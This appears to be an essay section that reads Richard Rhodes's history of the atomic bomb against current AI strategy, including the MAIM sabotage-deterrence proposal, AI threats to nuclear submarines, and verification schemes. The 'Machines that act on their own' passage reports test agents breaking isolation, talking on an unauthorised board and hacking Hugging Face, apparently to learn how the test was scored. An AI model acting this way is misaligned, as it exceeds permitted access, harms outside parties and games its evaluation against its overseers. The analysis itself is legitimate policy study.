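The most direct recent use of Rhodes is *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), in which the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita searches Rhodes's book for reasons why scientists would make something they thought might wipe out humanity. He finds that they believed nobody could stop a scientific discovery, and that the enemy would build the weapon if they didn't. States also wanted it as a mark of power. Even people who understood the danger couldn't quite believe in it, and Tallarita admits that the same is true of him and AI. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it.

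Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence and responsibility scientists have. Rhodes gives some support to each side. He told Patel that the bomb was essentially inevitable and that the war only sped it up. But he also described Joseph Rotblat, the one physicist who left Los Alamos once Germany was no longer a threat. Rotblat's departure shows that a scientist could leave, even though General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, threatened to have him arrested. But the work went on without him, which suggests that this kind of influence requires many people to act together.

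On peace, Tallarita says only that the bomb has "plausibly limited the risk of another world war", and he warns that some things are different this time. He doesn't claim that superintelligence would do the same. Anyone who wants to claim it has to build the argument from Rhodes's account of the bomb, and it would depend on five conditions:

1. Using the technology ruins the user as well as the victim.
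2. Everyone can see this beforehand.
3. Several sides hold the technology, and none can disarm the others.
4. It obeys its owners.
5. Holding it matters more than using it.

Nuclear weapons meet all five reasonably well, although historians still argue about whether that is what kept the peace.

### Ruin for the user

Today's AI does not ruin its users, who number more than a billion and include armed forces. Predictions of ruin are about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied this danger for many years. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". The builder would suffer along with everyone else, even if no enemy retaliated.

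If MIRI is right, ruin would follow from building superintelligence, whereas nuclear ruin follows from attacking another nuclear power. A government that believed MIRI would have a strong reason not to build it, and perhaps a reason to sabotage any rival that did, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But it would have no new reason to avoid an ordinary war over Taiwan or the Baltic.

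The best answer adapts the 1952 panel's argument that one side in a major war would probably end up making atomic bombs. A government losing a major war might likewise try to build a superintelligence, however risky it thought that was, because it had little left to lose. If everyone expected this, starting the war would look suicidal. But the losing side would have to finish in time, and the largest AI systems depend on enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which an enemy that was already winning could bomb.

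### No Hiroshima

People saw the danger of nuclear energy early. Tallarita quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who told an audience in 1904 that whoever tapped the energy inside atoms could destroy the earth, though Soddy did not expect it to happen. In the spring of 1941, the physicist James Chadwick realised that the bomb was inevitable. He started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he thought he had taken them every night since.

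Governments took longer to convince, and Rhodes thinks they needed to see a city destroyed. He told Walker that without Hiroshima, there would have been a real chance of somebody using the bomb later, because nobody would have known what it could do. One of the bomb's designers had wished that the world's leaders could watch an explosion on a Pacific island every five years, and Rhodes liked the idea and suggested doing it annually. By his account, even the effect of Hiroshima fades with time, and nuclear war, which used to rank first or second in surveys of what Americans feared most, fell to about 25th after the Cold War.

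There has been no such demonstration with AI. In August, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) left the title question of *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* open and found that experts disagreed widely. Elon Musk predicted an age of abundance, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of murderous robots, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's intuition was "we're toast". *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reported that a month later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied to such warnings by denying that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence. Nor could anyone settle the matter by testing a superintelligence on an empty island, because, unlike a hydrogen bomb, one that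 proved the pessimists right might not stay where its owners put it.

This range of estimates matters because a 10 per cent chance of ruin deters much less than a near certainty. Let *p* be the chance of ruin, *L* the loss if it comes, and *G* the gain if it doesn't. A cautious government holds back only when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

If *p* is 0.95, roughly what a country faces when it considers a nuclear attack on a superpower, a loss one-nineteenth the size of the gain is enough to deter. If *p* is 0.1, the loss must be more than nine times the gain.

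Extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so deterrence might still work if each government faced the choice alone. But a country that refrains from building superintelligence is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, whereas one that refrains from a nuclear attack avoids retaliation. If the rival is going ahead anyway, holding back leaves much of the danger in place and adds the risk of losing the race. Fear of losing it is the second motive Tallarita found in the Manhattan Project, and it is much stronger here than it was in 1940.

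Fear could still deter people without a disaster to confirm it. Frisch and Peierls worked out nuclear deterrence on paper five years before anyone exploded a bomb, and they only had to convince the British government. Only a few governments and companies can build the most advanced AI, so general agreement may be unnecessary. But all of their leaders would have to be persuaded, and each would have to know that the others were.

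### How long a lead lasts

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. Rhodes told Patel that the Soviets would probably have taken no longer without their spies. This fits his view that the design was never the hard part. The delay came from having to make enough plutonium or enriched uranium.

The gap in AI is much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, whereas plutonium in 1945 could not be copied. Raschka compared only released models, and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves, so the full gap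 is probably wider. It still looks like a matter of months, and several sides hold the technology.

But a lead of a few months in AI could matter more than America's four-year nuclear monopoly did. Suppose that AI improves itself, so that a lead compounds. If ability doubles once a year, a side three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the same side is 2^13, or about 8,000, times as capable. Nobody has a unit for ability that would make these figures exact, and nobody knows whether weekly doubling is possible, but the length of a lead means little unless we know how fast ability is growing. Progress was slow during the American monopoly after 1945. Rhodes says the country had a few partly assembled, handmade bombs, and that putting one together took almost as long as its batteries lasted.

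*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* develops the fast version, in which a government might use self-improving AI to automate its military research and get years or even centuries ahead of its rivals. It would still have to overcome their nuclear weapons to dominate them.

Two national-security researchers, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, think this would be very difficult. They told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who is stronger than on who is willing to take more risk. According to highlights of the interview by Rodriguez, this is why the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues the Russians care about, despite having far more money and industry. Lalwani also asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons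 were. If the system had missed one submarine, acting on the report could lead to the destruction of several cities.

Others expect the barrier to fall. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then build the means to destroy a rival's arsenal faster than the rival could build protection. The analyst Edward Geist doubts that better AI will favour the attacker. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that AI may be just as good at deception and could act as a "fog of war machine" that hides weapons instead of exposing them.

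For now the doubters seem to have the better case, because an attacker has to find nearly everything, while a defender has to hide only a few missiles. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this. If the doubters are right, nuclear weapons stop an AI leader from disarming its rivals, and AI would be straining a peace that already existed rather than keeping it. Lawfare, a site about national-security law, has published the same worry.

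Stability also depends on the number of sides. Rhodes's two-power standoffs are steadier than three-power ones partly because there are fewer relationships to manage. Two rivals have one, three have three, and five have ten. If only the American and Chinese governments count, AI looks like the stable case. If each leading company can act by itself, or anyone can download a model three months behind the best, AI looks much less stable than the Cold War.

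### Machines that act on their own

Unlike a warhead, an AI system can make plans and act on them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated on an unauthorised message board, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bryant writes as if all 1,200 took part, but a report that August by the independent evaluator METR put the number at about 700. METR also found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

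Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, which is a serious problem for deterrence. Deterrence combines a threat to hit back if attacked with a promise not to strike otherwise. An owner who can't stop its systems from attacking strangers can't keep that promise. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had little reason to believe that seven hundred American agents had acted on their own.

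Control over nuclear weapons has never been perfect either, as the near misses of the Cold War show. Unreliable AI might also make governments more careful. Rhodes told Patel that poison gas was never a very good weapon because it blew back over the lines of the people who released it, and he thinks this is part of why the armies of the Second World War did without it. Countries have a reason to avoid a weapon that might harm them, but they can still go to war with other weapons, as those armies did.

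### A technology that earns its keep

Since 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war, yet governments still pay heavily to own them. Tallarita notes that Rhodes cites the scholar Anne Harrington de Santana, who describes the bomb as a "fetish" and a marker of national power. It had little other value for many countries. Sweden, for example, could give up its work on the bomb without becoming any poorer. Swedish scientists told Rhodes that they had been working on small bombs to slow a Soviet tank advance, and gave up when they realised that two hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy their country.

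AI is valuable because of what it does when used. An idle model earns nothing, and companies have raised huge sums on the expectation that their models will be heavily used. Rhodes touched on this difference when Patel asked him about calls for a new Manhattan Project. He said the original was a secret government programme, and nobody was founding a start-up with investors' money to build the bomb. Military hopes for AI also depend on use. The Lawfare article reports that many leaders expect highly capable AI to be decisive in war, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on bringing a "country of geniuses" online in every data centre. Generals would want to use such systems rather than hold them in reserve like nuclear missiles.

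Nuclear energy also has everyday uses, and governments found a way to separate power stations from bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as Rhodes described it to Patel, countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with reactors. A similar bargain might leave everyday AI alone and restrict only the most dangerous systems, but it would need a clear line between the two. Uranium has a fairly good one, because most power stations run on fuel that is a few per cent uranium-235, while a bomb takes about 90 per cent. An AI model that repairs a bank's software can also look for ways to break into it. Even with uranium, the 1946 panel did not trust inspectors to tell peaceful work from military work.

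## Proposals for AI deterrence and for openness, 2025 to 2026

Rhodes thinks fear of the bomb stopped world-scale war, and he hopes openness between states could keep the peace once the bombs are gone. Both ideas have counterparts in current AI strategy, though most people proposing them did not get them from Rhodes or Bohr.

### Threatening the attempt

The best-known proposal based on fear is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of the proposal that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They cite neither Rhodes nor Bohr, and compare MAIM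 to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

The argument begins with the claim that a great power could not safely let a rival build superintelligence. A rival that alone had it could invent weapons faster than other countries could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.

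AI projects are easy to attack because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. A worried government could secretly sabotage a training run, openly attack the computers, bomb the data centre, or escalate to targets unrelated to AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends that states explain this escalation ladder to one another in advance. It suggests using an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning that a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. The paper describes this as the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, and also as a likely way to lose control.

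A government has little reason to start a project it expects to lose before finishing. As long as each side can see and reach the other's data centres, neither should need to panic, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortifying them in ways a rival would see as drastic. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can move to one they can verify.

Nuclear deterrence threatens a country for using the bomb but not for owning one, whereas MAIM threatens a country for trying to acquire the AI capability at all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Rhodes's peace depended on a second country getting the weapon, but MAIM would succeed only if no country acquired the capability. The closest Cold War equivalent would have been an American attack on the Soviet bomb programme before 1949, which never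 happened. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike and did not want to be the aggressors in a new war.

Threats have to come early because they would be worthless once the race to human-level AI is over. In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting is fairly safe between nuclear powers, because a country that absorbs an attack can still hit back. The loser of an AI race can't, because the winner then dominates it in every field. If the winner's system escapes control, the loser is ruined as well.

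### Delay, secrecy and early strikes

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. The threat of destruction therefore seems weak, because a state that ignores it risks losing little more than what it spent on the project.

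A me-too state is one that races mainly because its rivals do. If success would be worth 100 times what the programme costs, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 99 per cent of the time. A nuclear threat doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker would lose far more in retaliation than it had staked.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could come near such a success rate. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers can also return to a saved copy if a training run goes wrong. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

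Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They say the rival must spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing inspection, after which other states can consider "sober next steps". This concedes a good deal, because once sabotage has failed, those steps presumably include the heavier attacks that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

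Critics also doubt that anyone could say when the threat applies. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step gave China a clear reason to attack. David Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure, and no rival has tested what would trigger one. But an intelligence recursion could be harder to notice than a failure of the American power grid, because outsiders might easily miss the month in which a company's models stopped needing its researchers.

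Hidden projects make this worse. MIRI's essay calls the plan circular because states need inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but they are supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack when it does. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to supply this information, since they already spy on rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies learned to keep out spies and hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

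Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, and add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They blame the race to superintelligence, and they are right that it would create these fears with or without MAIM. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of such attacks, which would remove one of the reasons a nervous government has to wait.

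Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

Among the critics, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and propose to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Their proposal is closer to second strike than MAIM is, because it relies on surviving an attack. It would also make data centres less vulnerable, whereas MAIM needs them to stay vulnerable.

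### Parity and AI weapons

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby seems less worried about a rival catching up. In a June 2026 interview, released by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he said that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI "might be even a stabilizing thing". He argued that the United States dropped atomic bombs only while nobody else had them, and that once others did, the consequences of using them were too severe. This closely resembles Rhodes's reasoning.

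The historical support for Mallaby's argument is weaker than it sounds. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years after Nagasaki, and the United States dropped no atomic bombs in that time, even during the Berlin blockade. Parity also restrained the superpowers because each could destroy the other, and equally good AI programmes don't obviously give two countries that ability. Mallaby's argument is stronger as a reply to MAIM. Delaney agrees that the gap between the United States and China matters more than any threshold, so if China stayed nearly level, it would have less to fear and less reason to attack.

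Mallaby is more worried about AI spreading to criminals and terrorists. He expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos, a model with formidable hacking skills, and then to release the weights for anyone to download. He would have the United States lift some of its restrictions on chip exports in return for China's help in preventing that.

Alexander Karp wants AI weapons to be the next deterrent. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a 2023 essay for The New York Times, he urged American engineers to build them despite their qualms. *The Technological Republic* (2025), which he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, argues that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that one built on AI will follow. Karp runs Palantir, which sells AI targeting software to the Pentagon, so he stands to gain if governments accept his argument.

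His argument shares Rhodes's premise that a weapon can keep the peace. But Rhodes's reason was that the bomb was too destructive to use, and armies already use military AI. In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), the journalist Joshua Keating cited reports that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza, with an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Such weapons may deter an enemy who expects to lose to them, as good tanks do, but they don't make victory pointless.

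### Could AI expose the submarines?

AI could also weaken existing nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile missiles or by cutting leaders off from their forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed these possibilities with 80,000 Hours, and many of their doubts are based on physics.

Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it and adds a lot of noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which respond to a steel hull, and with satellite radar, which might pick up a faint wake. But the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at once, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also confuse the search by playing recorded submarine sounds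 underwater.

Mobile missiles on land look more exposed. Satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can study, and AI could shrink the area to search by orders of magnitude. But countermeasures such as nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks are cheap. Missile defence has a similar cost problem, because decoys are usually cheaper than the interceptors they draw off.

Winter-Levy is least sure about hacking. Nuclear command networks probably have weaknesses, and AI may find them. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. The weapons also don't need modern computers. According to Lawfare, the first bombs contained no computers, and intercontinental missiles can run on technology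 familiar in the 1950s.

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much rides on the odds. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike pays only if victory is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, victory must be worth 102 to justify an attack if π is 0.5, about 12 if π is 0.9, and about 2 if π is 0.99. AI could therefore make an attack much more tempting without making success certain. The defender is protected because nobody can measure π beforehand, and an attacker who overestimates it loses cities.

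Former American officials disagree about how long missile submarines will stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Chris McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" and would not bet on hiding such large objects for even the next 5 to 10 years. Pranay Vaddi didn't think detection was close. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who worked through the likely moves and countermoves and expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Stefanick's case is more specific than McGuire's, but it assumes that defenders have time to respond. Winter-Levy acknowledges that a country might not notice a sudden improvement in a rival's AI analysis of existing intelligence, even if it threatened that country's submarines.

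Even if countries keep their second-strike capability, their efforts to protect it could make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions moving launchers faster, communicating less with forces in the field, and giving lower-level commanders the authority to fire. This matters for Rhodes's thesis because he credits luck and cautious officers with getting the world through the Cold War. One of those officers was Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged an apparent American missile launch on his screen to be a false alarm. Keating worries that people who trust AI more than Petrov trusted his computer will be slower to doubt it.

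### What to tell a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja think fear will lead to openness, because states won't accept inspectors without a strong reason. Bohr expected the reverse, because he worried that approaching Stalin late would look like coercion. A demand for inspection backed by a threat of sabotage is also coercive.

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak draws on Rhodes's book to distinguish two kinds of information that Bohr's "openness" could cover, the fact that a project exists and how to build the weapon. Hiding the project's existence achieved little, because foreign physicists noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing, and Soviet spies supplied the rest. Barak reports Rhodes's estimate that stolen technical details, such as how to detonate a plutonium bomb by implosion, saved the Soviet Union about two years. (Rhodes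 told Patel that the spies probably saved no time, so he may have changed his mind.) Barak thinks Bohr was right to want more sharing of general information, and that secrecy after the war contributed to the arms race by letting Americans overestimate Soviet progress.

Barak's distinction fits Bohr's wartime plan, a private talk with Stalin, better than his 1950 letter, which asked for much freer access to information. It also fits AI, because a government could tell its rivals how many chips a project uses and how its models did on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping the weights and training methods secret. Secrecy matters more here than it did with the bomb, because a thief with the weights has a finished model and needs only the chips to run it.

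Researchers on verification are trying to make that kind of partial disclosure possible. Satellites could count missile silos in the Cold War without anyone's permission, and they can also find data centres, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check it against the training run the owner had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent methods, including monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, but warned that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

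MIRI's essay would avoid some of this difficulty by drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. The Acheson–Lilienthal panel reasoned the same way about uranium mines, though the essay doesn't mention this precedent. Like the panel's approach, the rule would also restrict peaceful uses.

Countries that wanted to slow AI down together would need something close to Bohr's openness, because each would have to know what the others were doing. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Mallaby said that no lab could change much by stopping alone, and that a slowdown would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. He also wants a federal authority to test the most powerful models before release, much as regulators vet new drugs. A stricter version would put government evaluators inside the labs to watch models during training.

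Such evaluators would tell Washington what American companies were doing. But Bohr was concerned with what rivals knew about each other, and Beijing would learn nothing unless Washington passed it on. Inspection at home could still be a useful start, because a government can't make believable promises about labs it can't see into.

The American and Chinese governments have made one shared statement on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, wouldn't call it an agreement, and he said that each military closely guards how it is adopting AI. So neither government has any way to check whether the other is keeping its promise.
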